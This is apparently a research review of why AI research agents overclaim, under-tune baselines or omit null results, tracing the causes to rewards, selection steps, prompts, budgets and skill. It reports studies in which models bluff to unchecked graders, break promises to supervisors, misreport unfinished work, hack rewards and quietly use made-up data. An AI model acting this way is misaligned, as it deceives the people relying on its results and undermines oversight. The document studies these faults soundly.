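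A supplied baseline can still be weak. One of the tasks was to improve GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. A small model trained with the supplied version scored 48.0% on a mathematics test. A search guided by Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4% by dropping two standard parts of the algorithm and carefully tuning the hyperparameters. The best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment reached 68.8%, so a good student could also improve on the supplied version by about 21 points. On the other task, the agents cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the human record was 2.1 minutes.

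### Models before and after reinforcement learning

Si and colleagues also used these scores to train a model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas. The average reward rose, but the best idea in each round did not improve. On the language-model task, the model increasingly proposed two simple changes, one of which was averaging the weights from several points in training. These two changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 by the end.

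Part of the rise in the average probably came from fewer crashes, since an idea whose code failed earned zero. Si and colleagues suspect that complicated ideas crashed more often and that the model learned to avoid them. On the mathematics task, the average rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, still below the unmodified baseline's 48.0%.

This is the closest published case to training a model on research outcomes, and the training made the model cautious. A model trained this way might hide no failures and still report few, because it takes few risks. The experiment can't show whether the model would have weakened its baseline or misreported a result, because the model had no control over either.

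Experiments on mathematics problems show how a reward can discourage a model from admitting failure. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They then gave the models problems with missing or contradictory information, where the right response was "I don't know". Training cut the refusal rate on these problems by more than 80% in some cases. Afterwards, none of the models refused more than 2% of the unanswerable problems that Shi and colleagues had written.

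Every problem in that training set had an answer, so refusing never earned a reward. Training on research tasks could have the same flaw if developers choose only tasks on which an improvement is known to exist, because answering "no improvement found" would never earn a reward either.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a reward of this kind teaches a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short program and gives a verdict. If it calls the program correct, the grader doesn't check and always pays $b$. If it calls the program buggy, it must supply an input on which the program fails, and the grader pays $r$ if the input works. On a buggy program, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always pays. If the model finds a working input with probability $p$, an honest attempt pays $pr$ on average, so honesty should survive when

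$$\frac{pr}{b}>1 .$$

One of the models found a working input 73.5% of the time before this training, so the reward for a valid bug report had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

The prediction held up well for small models on code, logic and arithmetic tasks. No run that started above the threshold ended with the model bluffing almost every time. Models that started below it generally did end up bluffing, unless their ability to find valid evidence improved fast enough to prevent it.

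The full rule also accounts for programs that really are correct. Rewarding the verdict "correct" on those makes the model more likely to give it for buggy ones too. A training step therefore increases honesty only if

$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the strength of that pull and $\tilde p$ is the model's current success rate, weighted toward programs on which it still gives both verdicts. The pull weakens as training goes on, so models just above the threshold bluffed more at first and then recovered.

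A claimed improvement that nobody reruns resembles the unchecked "correct", and a null result with full logs resembles the bug report. If a documented null result earns no reward, $r$ is zero and the model cannot pass the threshold, however skilled it is. The comparison is loose, because a reviewer can partly check a claimed improvement, but it explains how a model could learn to overclaim without seeing an example in a paper.

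Larger models also become more responsive to graders during reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in its training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of artificial documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

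| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference matters more than the individual rates, because both sets of documents discussed honesty and may have made promises more prominent. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports gave a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing documents better, and found none that accounted for the change. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently.

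These results suggest another way for papers and reward to combine. The documents described what graders reward, not how AI systems behave, and the late checkpoint acted on that information. Machine-learning papers, reviews and complaints about peer review contain plenty of evidence that reviewers like gains. A model trained to produce what graders reward could use that evidence when the context suggests a reviewer will read its output, even if it never copied a weak baseline from a paper. Nobody seems to have tested this.

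The o3 experiments also fit OpenAI's explanation for why o3 sometimes made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often leave requested work unfinished and commonly mislead users about it. The paper cites OpenAI's explanation and suggests that training rewards the appearance of completion, but it does not test this.

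### Preference training

People who rate answers usually see the answer but not the work behind it, so a pleasing report can get as much reward as a true one. The largest change in a before-and-after comparison comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which studied a shopping assistant built on Llama-3-8b before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product.

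| What the assistant knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs had changed much less than its claims, so the claims had mostly stopped reflecting them. Similarly, in one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, a simple classifier could still identify the right answer from a model's internal activity after the model had collapsed into bluffing.

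The shopping assistant also made more statements that were true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. These rose by 57.8%, and after training they harmed customers' decisions more than plainly unsupported claims did. Positive framing in a paper is often true but misleading in the same way.

The effect was much smaller outside the shop setting. On 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, misleading truths rose by about 8% and unsupported claims by about 9%. The models were also small and old, and their training rewarded only immediate satisfaction, whereas developers of current models also reward many other things. The study shows that preference training can make a model's claims differ from its beliefs, but it doesn't show how much this has happened in the models that now write papers.

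Evidence from research tasks is weaker. Trehan and Chopra didn't test their idea that preference training made their agents optimistic. The similarity Bao and colleagues found between base and post-trained models concerned only which hypotheses a model proposes, whereas the shopping study concerned what a model reports once it has the facts. Preference training could distort a model's reports without changing which hypotheses it proposes.

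### Choosing among finished attempts

A scaffold that keeps the best-looking attempt can bias a paper without any training. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested this in two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and Sakana AI's AI Scientist v2. They invented a task to rule out answers remembered from pretraining. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, labelled accept or reject according to a hidden rule, such as requiring exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

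Both agents have a step in which a language model judges the experiments so far and picks one to build on or report. Luo and colleagues call this step a "reward function", but it isn't used for training. Researchers should choose among methods by validation scores and use the test data only once, at the end. Choosing an experiment by its test score at this step repeats the error of reporting the best of many runs.

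Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects from each agent and took five attempts from each project, with the same ranking on training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version with only the test scores reversed, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They ran the selection step ten times on each version of each project, giving 200 choices per column.

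| Rank on training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

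A selector that ignored test scores would have made the same choices in both versions, while one that used only test scores would have reversed its choices. The average rank of Agent Laboratory's choices moved from 1.40 to 2.28, about 27% of the way to a full reversal. For AI Scientist v2, the average rank moved from 1.31 to 3.49, about 64% of the way. AI Scientist v2 compares all the attempts at once, while Agent Laboratory grades them one by one, which may explain some of the difference.

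This is good evidence for the second premise about selection, that the selector favours flattering results. It doesn't show how much this preference inflates the results in ordinary papers. In real projects, validation and test scores usually agree, so a selector that uses test scores will often choose the same attempt as one that doesn't.

The experiment also doesn't show how training affected the model. The same model chose in both conditions, and only the numbers it saw changed. Its preference for high test scores could come from post-training, from papers that present the highest-scoring method as the best, or from a prompt that asks for the most promising attempt. Isolating the effect of training would require repeating the test with the same model before and after training. The experiment didn't vary the baselines either. A selector that looks for the largest margin would favour attempts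 with weak baselines, but these selectors didn't have that choice.

In a second experiment, the agents had to choose four of 20 datasets, which ranged from easy to very hard and had meaningless names. AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across five levels of difficulty when it saw only the names, with 18.0% of its choices at the easiest level. When it also saw the best previous score on each dataset, that share rose to 47.1%. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were, in 82.4% of runs with the scores and 79.6% of runs without them.

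AI Scientist v2's preference for datasets with high previous scores is more consistent with seeking high scores than with seeking a large margin over previous methods. If the best previous method scores 95%, a new one can gain at most 5 points, so an agent seeking a large margin would choose harder datasets. AI Scientist v2 may also have treated a high previous score as a sign of a reliable dataset. Agent Laboratory's choices look careless, since the list was in random order.

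Two other experiments found no deliberate cheating. In one, Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so an agent that hadn't seen the test answers could reach only about 80% or 70% accuracy. A higher score would suggest that the agent had looked at them. They found no peeking in 40 runs. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a short talk about the study, Kasirzadeh (2025) says that the agents do peek, but the published results don't support this.

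Some runs did beat the limit, but for a different reason. AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs, where it had used only part of the data or made up its own dataset, and the final papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and didn't disclose it in either. Luo and colleagues suspect that the selection step favours quick routes to a high score, though a smaller dataset also saves time.

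In the other experiment, agents could report two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to examples with many shapes and the other to examples with many colours. Wrong labels made one of them look worse, so an agent biased towards good results would report only the other. The order of the measures in the instructions affected what was reported more than the results did. When the shape measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it looked worse. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. AI Scientist v2 also often reported both, or replaced them with measures of its own.

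The bias appeared when a step compared finished attempts by their scores, but not when the agent decided which of two measures to report. This pattern is more consistent with selection than with a general tendency to make results look impressive.

Selection can also act on the written paper. Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, had copies of Agent Laboratory build on one another's papers and found that some papers reported results that didn't match the experiments. They speculate that this was partly caused by a step that graded drafts by a leading conference's criteria and kept the top one, which would favour drafts that reported higher scores, whether or not the scores were real. They didn't test this, and they describe another cause unrelated to grading. A component that repaired crashing code sometimes deleted the method and left a placeholder, and some programs printed realistic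 accuracies drawn at random.

A reviewer who sees only the finished paper has little chance of detecting that its results were selected. Luo and colleagues gave an automated judge 200 projects, half of which had selected results by their test scores. The judge was right 53.5% of the time from the paper alone, barely better than guessing, and 70% of the time with the logs and code. The third premise, that no later step corrects the choice, is therefore plausible wherever reviewers don't receive the logs and code. This result also supports the premise that judges in preference training can't tell real success from apparent success.

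Selecting on a score doesn't always encourage cheating, however. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites an agent's scaffold and keeps the versions with better grades. Successive selected agents did less reward hacking on 38 held-out cases that required writing faster code for graphics processors. The designers had deliberately separated the grade used to select agents from the signal each agent worked toward. They couldn't identify which rewrites had reduced the hacking, so the result shows that hacking can decline under selection on scores, but not how to make it decline.

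### Rewards that favour honesty

If reward can teach a model to overclaim, a different reward should be able to teach it not to. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for refusing them. One model's refusal rate on their unanswerable problems rose from 2% to 90%. Its refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions also rose, from 9% to 99%, although all the training problems were mathematical. Accuracy on most ordinary tests fell by a few points at most. The smallest of the four models barely changed, so the method may only work for models that can recognise an unanswerable problem.

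The o3 experiment also suggests this. When the model believed the grader rewarded honesty, more reinforcement learning reduced how often it broke its promise, from 24% early in training to 9% late in training. When it believed the opposite, more training made it less honest. Its honesty depends on what it thinks the grader rewards, and could disappear if it expects a reviewer who cares only about gains.

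This is a serious objection to the simplest form of the reward hypothesis. Learning from rewards doesn't necessarily teach a model to overclaim, because what it learns depends on what is rewarded. Some automated reviewers already give credit for candid negative results, as the ResearchArena scores showed, and an agent trained to satisfy them could learn to report failures. To explain a particular agent's papers by reward, one has to know what its developers rewarded, and they seldom release that information.

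Increasing the reward for the honest verdict helps only up to a point. When Bottman and Oblomkov set $pr/b$ to 3, both of their code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Rewarding null results too much could similarly produce agents that give up on good ideas, the fault that Kirgis and colleagues saw in their shadow evaluations. Those agents received no training for that project, so this parallel does not explain their behavior.

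Bottman and Oblomkov also found that the order of rewards matters. They first trained a model on one of their logic tasks with a generous reward for valid evidence, then cut the reward. When the same model was trained at the lower reward from the start, it gave the honest verdict at most 47% of the time. After the generous start, it stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. The early training had made it better at finding evidence, so honesty was still worthwhile after the cut. An agent that is good at building strong baselines and informative experiments might likewise need less extra reward to report what they show.

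A model can also satisfy a reward for accuracy by claiming less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that avoided false statements by putting less information in their answers, and the researchers had to add rewards that balanced accuracy against the quality of the response. A research agent could similarly write an honest paper that reports little. A developer who wants useful null results would have to reward experiments that could have detected a gain, as well as honest reports of not finding one.

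## Other explanations: the request, the budget and missing skill

An agent can weaken a baseline or oversell a result without copying published papers or having been trained in a way that favoured impressive outcomes. The user may have asked for a gain, the computing time may have run out, or the model may not recognise an unfair comparison. The evidence is strongest for the user's request, since changing one instruction can reverse an agent's conclusion from the same data. A small budget explains limited experiments better than it explains unfair comparisons. Missing skill is a more plausible explanation for older models, although even strong recent ones miss about a fifth of the flaws that researchers plant in experimental designs.

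### Asking for a result

Most experiments on requests come from social science, where researchers can give every agent the same data and change only the prompt. Asher and colleagues (2026) used four political-science datasets that had produced null or nearly null results. They combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure to find a significant effect. Two coding agents ran each of the eight prompts ten times on each dataset, for 640 sessions in all. Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Reporting Under Pressure* that both agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and that both refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. The agents did comply with some indirect wordings, and the estimates then grew most in studies that left the analyst the most choices.

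The agents' default behaviour doesn't look like imitation of the literature. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) examined about 100,000 political-science articles and found that fewer than 2% of those using statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. A model that had learned this pattern should have tried hard to find effects in Asher and colleagues' data. But political scientists had already published the four null results, so the agents may have known to expect them.

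*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) separated an agent's estimates from its verdict. Claude Code and Codex tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the task 20 times under each of three prompts.

| Prompt | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported it |
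|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| The agent believes the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select the results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's verdicts flipped, but its regression estimates barely changed. The share of estimates that were negative and significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

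Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the flip to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code stated in advance what would count as support in 11 of its 20 plans, for example at least four of six coefficients being negative and significant. Under the instruction to find support, it did so in only 8. Missing rules don't seem to be the whole explanation, because runs with a rule flipped too. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule supported the hypothesis, while at least 6 of the 8 did under the instruction to find support. Claude Code seems to have written rules and then ignored them, since only 2 of the 20 conclusions under that instruction quoted a rule set in advance, compared with 10 under the neutral prompt.

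It is less clear whether a stated belief is enough to bias an agent. It made little difference to Alizadeh and colleagues' agents, but Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a large effect on the same immigration question. They gave agents opposing beliefs and told them to analyse the data rigorously, but did not ask for any particular result. The gap between agents with opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. It was near zero in the first of ten rounds of analysis, widened as the agents chose what to try next, and widened again when they picked a result to report. A gap about 40% as large remained when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection to welfare attitudes.

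Two differences in design could explain why the studies disagree. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. Miao and colleagues also required each agent to fit 100 statistical models and report one, which left a lot of room for selection. An agent that tries many versions of a new method and reports one has similar room for selection.

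In nearly 5,000 runs with four models and three datasets, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*) found that stated beliefs had modest effects and requests had large ones. Moving from the most sceptical prompt to the most confirmation-seeking one raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Asking for confirmation also made the analyses worse. An automated auditor rejected 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs under the neutral prompt and 41% when the prompt asked the model to look for supporting analyses.

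### Small changes of wording

A request can influence a model without telling it to select anything. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave 14 models simulated price data from hospitals before and after a merger. Prices eventually rose by 7% to 10% in three departments and were unaffected by the merger in three others. One prompt said that the user wanted to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, and another said that the user wanted to show that they did not. Allen and Peterson measured how far the second wording pulled the estimate down:

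$$\text{compliance}=\frac{\text{neutral estimate}-\text{estimate under pressure}}{\text{neutral estimate}} .$$

If a model's estimate fell from 2% to 0.5%, its compliance would be 0.75. Across 2,160 responses, some of them to a version of the task about shops instead of hospitals, the models that were most accurate under the neutral wording generally shifted most under pressure. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply.

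Allen and Peterson call this a trade-off between intelligence and integrity. One possible reason is that a more capable model knows more defensible ways to analyse the data and is better at guessing what the user wants. A model might also read "I want to show" as an assignment to argue one side, but it should then say so rather than just report a smaller effect. The result is a reason not to assume that better models will fix the problem by themselves, although the models tested date from early 2026 or before.

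A request can also produce unwarranted doubt. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of results and recorded 30 responses for each combination of summary and prompt. When they asked for the harshest criticism of a real effect, 29 of the 30 responses wrongly cast doubt on it. When they asked for the strongest case that a well-powered null result mattered, 27 responses changed in tone, but none changed the conclusion. In a separate check of all 480 responses, only 5 made a result look better than it was.

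These numbers come from one automated judge, but they suggest that the request could also explain negative papers. If harsh criticism can make a model stop claiming a real effect, the automated reviewers in the shadow evaluations may also have led the agents to narrow their claims without collecting better evidence.

### From fixed data to machine-learning experiments

The social-science results show that requests can bias conclusions. Asher and colleagues saw more inflation where analysts had more choices, which suggests that the bias could be larger in machine learning. An analyst with a fixed dataset can choose only how to analyse it, but a machine-learning agent also produces its own data by training models, so it can weaken a baseline before it has any result to interpret.

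However, an agent has fewer results to choose from when experiments are slow and expensive. In Miao and colleagues' study, an agent needed about 15 minutes and $1.68 to fit its 100 models and write up one of them, whereas training 100 neural networks can take days.

The agents' refusals may not carry over to machine-learning requests either. Searching for a significant p-value is a well-known offence in social science, and the agents recognised it. "Improve our optimizer until it beats AdamW" sounds like ordinary engineering, but it can lead to the same selection of favourable results if nobody tunes AdamW. No published experiment seems to have compared that request with a neutral one, such as asking whether the optimizer beats AdamW after equal tuning.

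The request can't explain everything in agents' papers, since the three ResearchArena agents had the same guidelines but differed widely in how accurately they reported their results. The request also isn't fully separate from reward, because preference training may be part of why models try to please users. But a user who gets inflated results because of a biased request can change the request without waiting for a developer to train the model differently.

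### Running out of compute

Testing twenty configurations of AdamW takes twenty training runs, and an agent with a few hours on one GPU may not have time for them. ResearchArena offers some support for this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that all three agents ran too few experiments more often in fields that need a GPU than in those that need only a CPU. Claude Code did so in 8 of 24 GPU papers and 2 of 15 CPU papers. That difference could be chance for one agent, but the other two agents differed in the same direction.

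When experiments take little compute, an agent may also do more of them than it planned. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, Claude Code's plans implied about 20 regressions per run, and it delivered 53 on average. Codex, however, planned about 19 and delivered 18.

On the other hand, agents often stop before using up their budget. Those in the shadow evaluations left more than half of their model credit unspent, and faster hardware didn't improve Codex's review scores in ResearchArena. Agents can also use the same budget very differently. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes six runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour. Claude Code ran 12 or 13 experiments per run, while Codex ran between 16 and 30, so one agent can complete twice as many trials as another under the same time limit.

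The budget also includes the text that an agent reads and writes while it works, so a scaffold that stops a model early can make its work look careless. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents re-implement the analyses in social-science papers. GPT-5.4 did better in the OpenCode scaffold than in Codex's own command-line program, and they attribute the difference to much heavier use of tokens in OpenCode.

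A more basic objection to the budget explanation is that a shortage of compute limits the total number of runs but doesn't determine how an agent divides them. With six runs, an agent could give three to each method, and neither would have an expected advantage. If it gives five to its own method and one to the baseline, its method gains an expected lead of 1.16 points under the assumptions of the earlier tuning example. Giving the agent more runs reduces that lead only a little if it keeps dividing them five to one.

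| Runs for the new method | Runs for the baseline | Expected lead of an equally good method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.64 |

Twenty times the compute removes less than half of the false lead, while an equal split removes all of it at no extra cost.

A shortage could still cause an unequal split if the agent works on its own method first and has little time left for the baseline. In that case, scheduling the baseline first should help. FARS does this, and its reviewers still often complained about weak baselines. They might have complained more often under the opposite order, but running out of time at the end can't be the main cause of the remaining complaints.

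### Not recognising the flaw

An agent can run an experiment correctly without noticing that the experiment can't support the claim being made. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers, with the original data and code supplied. It concludes that agents are becoming reliable at carrying out established analyses, but leaves open whether they can choose the right method themselves. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that current agents can make subtle errors even in well-defined hypothesis tests.

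In an informal demonstration in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code a behavioural dataset on 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. Claude Code compared the variables in pairs and reported that more educated people had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. Among about 50 independent comparisons of unrelated variables, the smallest p-value averages about 0.02, so a search of that size could produce a result like this by chance. The request for interesting patterns may have contributed to the error, but a careful analyst would have corrected for the number of comparisons.

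In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of judgement in machine learning. They reconstructed experiment proposals from highly rated conference papers and had a language model copy each one with one flaw added. The typical edit changed 2% of a proposal of about 1,050 words. One class of flaw gave a method an unfair advantage, such as more tuning or more information. Models had to pick the sounder design from each of 1,858 pairs. They saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if they chose correctly both times, so guessing would score 25%.

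Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in 77.9% of pairs, compared with only 43% for Opus 4.6, the model that Claude Code used in ResearchArena. Opus 4.6 scored lower partly because its choice often changed with the order of the pair. Missing skill is therefore a more plausible explanation for Claude Code's ResearchArena papers than for work by newer models. The scores cover many kinds of flaw, including data leakage and badly chosen metrics, so they don't show how often a model would spot a weak baseline. They may also understate the models' ability, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for several models and estimate from a human check that about 14% of the remaining pairs don't contain a clear flaw.

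In their explanations, the models often identified the flaw and then dismissed it. One common mistake was to treat standard practice as proof of a sound design. In this mistake, missing skill overlaps with imitation. If most papers run the baseline with default settings, a model that equates common with correct will approve of default settings, and the papers will have influenced its judgement even if it never deliberately copies them.

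Models overlook some flaws that they can detect when prompted. On a harder set of 896 pairs, accuracy rose when Ebadian and colleagues told the models that one design was flawed, and rose further when they named the type of flaw. More reasoning also helped every model, with diminishing returns, but it usually didn't make up for a weaker model. Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning setting matched or beat most other models at their highest.

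### Why good judges can still run bad experiments

*Tampered ML* tests whether models recognise flaws, and Ebadian and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure whether models introduce them. In the test, a judge is asked to compare a sound design with a flawed one, whereas an agent at work usually has only its own design. When models scored each proposal separately, Opus 5 rated the sound version higher 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

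Even a model that can recognise a flaw has to look for it and then act on what it finds. The chance that it corrects a given flaw is

$$P(\text{corrects})=P(\text{checks})\times P(\text{recognises}\mid\text{checks})\times P(\text{acts}\mid\text{recognises}).$$

If a model checked half of its comparisons, recognised 80% of the flaws in those it checked and acted on three quarters of the flaws it recognised, it would correct only 30% of all flaws. Better judgement raises only the recognition rate. A scaffold can raise the share of comparisons that are checked by giving the checks to a separate agent, as Trehan and Chopra's pipeline did.

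Unequal tuning is especially hard to catch because it may never appear in the experiment's plan. An agent can start with a fair plan, improve its own method after each disappointing run, and never return to the baseline. Each step is reasonable on its own. Miao and colleagues' agents reached opposing conclusions in much the same way, yet an automated reviewer found no major error in 86% of their analyses. Human experts judged a sample of 40 analyses, and for 31 of them, most of the experts found no major error.

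Missing skill also differs from the other causes in the direction of the errors it produces. A model that can't distinguish fair comparisons from unfair ones should sometimes handicap its own method, for example by giving the baseline more data. If nearly all of its unfair comparisons favour its own method, something else must be causing the bias, even if poor judgement explains why the model fails to correct them.

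### What each cause predicts

The three causes make different predictions about what would happen to an agent's papers if someone changed one condition and left the rest alone.

| Main cause | Ask whether the method works, not for a gain | Allow more compute and time | Use a more capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Fewer inflated conclusions | Little improvement, or more results to select from | Little improvement, and perhaps greater compliance |
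| The budget | Little change | More tuning of baselines and fewer dropped comparisons | Some improvement, if the model wastes fewer runs |
| Missing skill | Little change, unless the request names the flaw | More reasoning helps somewhat, more training runs do not | Fewer unfair comparisons in either direction |

One cause can also mask another. An agent that lacks both compute and judgement may spend a larger budget on its own method and leave the baselines weak, which would wrongly suggest that compute was never short. A more capable model may build better baselines when the request is neutral but also follow a biased request more closely. Both effects could then grow without changing the average quality of its baselines across ordinary users.

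## Experiments that could tell the causes apart

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that separates imitation from reward as a cause of weak baselines or missing null results. Five kinds of test could do so. Researchers have already run similar tests on other behaviours, most often sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Those studies show that the tests are feasible and that the result can depend on the choice of measure.

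### Faults on which the hypotheses disagree

If a developer rewards an agent for large gains and the agent under-tunes its baselines, the agent may have learned this from papers or from the reward. An experiment can tell these causes apart only if copying papers and earning reward would lead to different behaviour.

| | The fault earns reward | The fault earns nothing, or costs reward |
|---|---|---|
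| **Common in papers** | An under-tuned baseline, when the reward is the margin: fits both | Running a new optimizer with AdamW's settings: points to imitation |
| **Rare in papers** | Scores typed into the code: points to reward | Giving the baseline extra training data by mistake: points to missing skill |

The Lion optimizer works best with about six times AdamW's weight decay. An agent that proposes Lion but copies AdamW's settings follows a common convention and lowers its own method's score. Researchers would have to check that the agent knows weight decay needs tuning before they attributed the mistake to imitation, since an agent that didn't know this would make the same mistake.

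A developer can also change whether the reward favors a fault. If the reward is the new method's score alone, weakening the baseline doesn't increase the reward. If an agent trained this way still under-tunes its baselines, it probably learned to do so elsewhere, or is saving effort.

| Test | What researchers measure | Prediction of imitation | Prediction of reward | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
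| Training stages | Tuning planned for each method, at every stage of one open model | Unequal plans exist after pretraining | Unequal plans appear or grow with reward training | Stages differ in more than reward |
| Papers crossed with reward | Share of runs with an under-tuned baseline | Depends on the papers | Depends on the reward | Papers with weak baselines differ in other ways |
| Research fields | Error in predicted success rates | Largest where the literature is most skewed | Similar in every field | Fields differ in difficulty and familiarity |
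| Random labels | Tuning given to each of two methods | Follows the label "ours" | Follows the payoff | "Ours" hints at what the user wants |
| Document tracing | Change in the fault after removing influential documents | The fault shrinks | The fault remains | Influence scores also pick up shared topics |

### One model at every stage of training

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers released its training data and checkpoints from every stage of training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a second model with a similar release. Anyone can therefore compare the same model before and after each stage.

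A model that has only been through pretraining continues text and can't work as an agent, so researchers would have to collect experiment plans rather than have it run experiments. They could write the start of a methods section that introduces a new optimizer and AdamW, stop where the settings begin, and have every checkpoint continue it many times. They would then count the configurations planned for each method. They would need to report the total separately from how it is split between the two methods, because post-training might lead a model to plan more tuning for both without making the comparison less fair.

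Sycophancy research can go wrong without such a separation. A model changes its answer only when a user's suggestion outweighs its initial confidence, so a count of changed answers mixes the influence of the suggestion with the model's confidence. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured these separately in 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every pretrained-only model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But these models largely kept their answers when a user simply objected, while every post-trained model gave way more often. Weak baselines might also have separate origins, with outdated choices coming from one training stage and unequal tuning from another.

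Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy in three open models at different stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains models on demonstrations of good answers, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the final versions. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Many researchers had blamed preference training without testing the earlier stages.

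On one benchmark, however, Yang and colleagues found that pretrained-only models abandoned correct answers under pressure 59% to 78% of the time, more often than at any later stage of training. This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, but the two groups used different methods. Yang and colleagues had another model grade free-form answers to increasingly forceful rebuttals, while Yao and colleagues measured the probabilities of multiple-choice answers after a plain objection. A test of experiment plans should therefore use at least two formats, chosen in advance.

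The experiments also need more than one model family. On a benchmark of agreement with users' opinions, the last stage of reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3's score from 81.8% to 93.5%, but the same kind of stage added only 1.5 points to Tülu 3's. Larger comparisons are possible, since *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages.

Comparing only the start and end of a training stage can also mislead, because it misses changes in between. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used 76 tasks to track how often Olmo 3 pursued means that serve almost any goal, such as gaining resources. The rate rose from 38% before reinforcement learning to 46% after 200 steps, then fell to 12% by the end.

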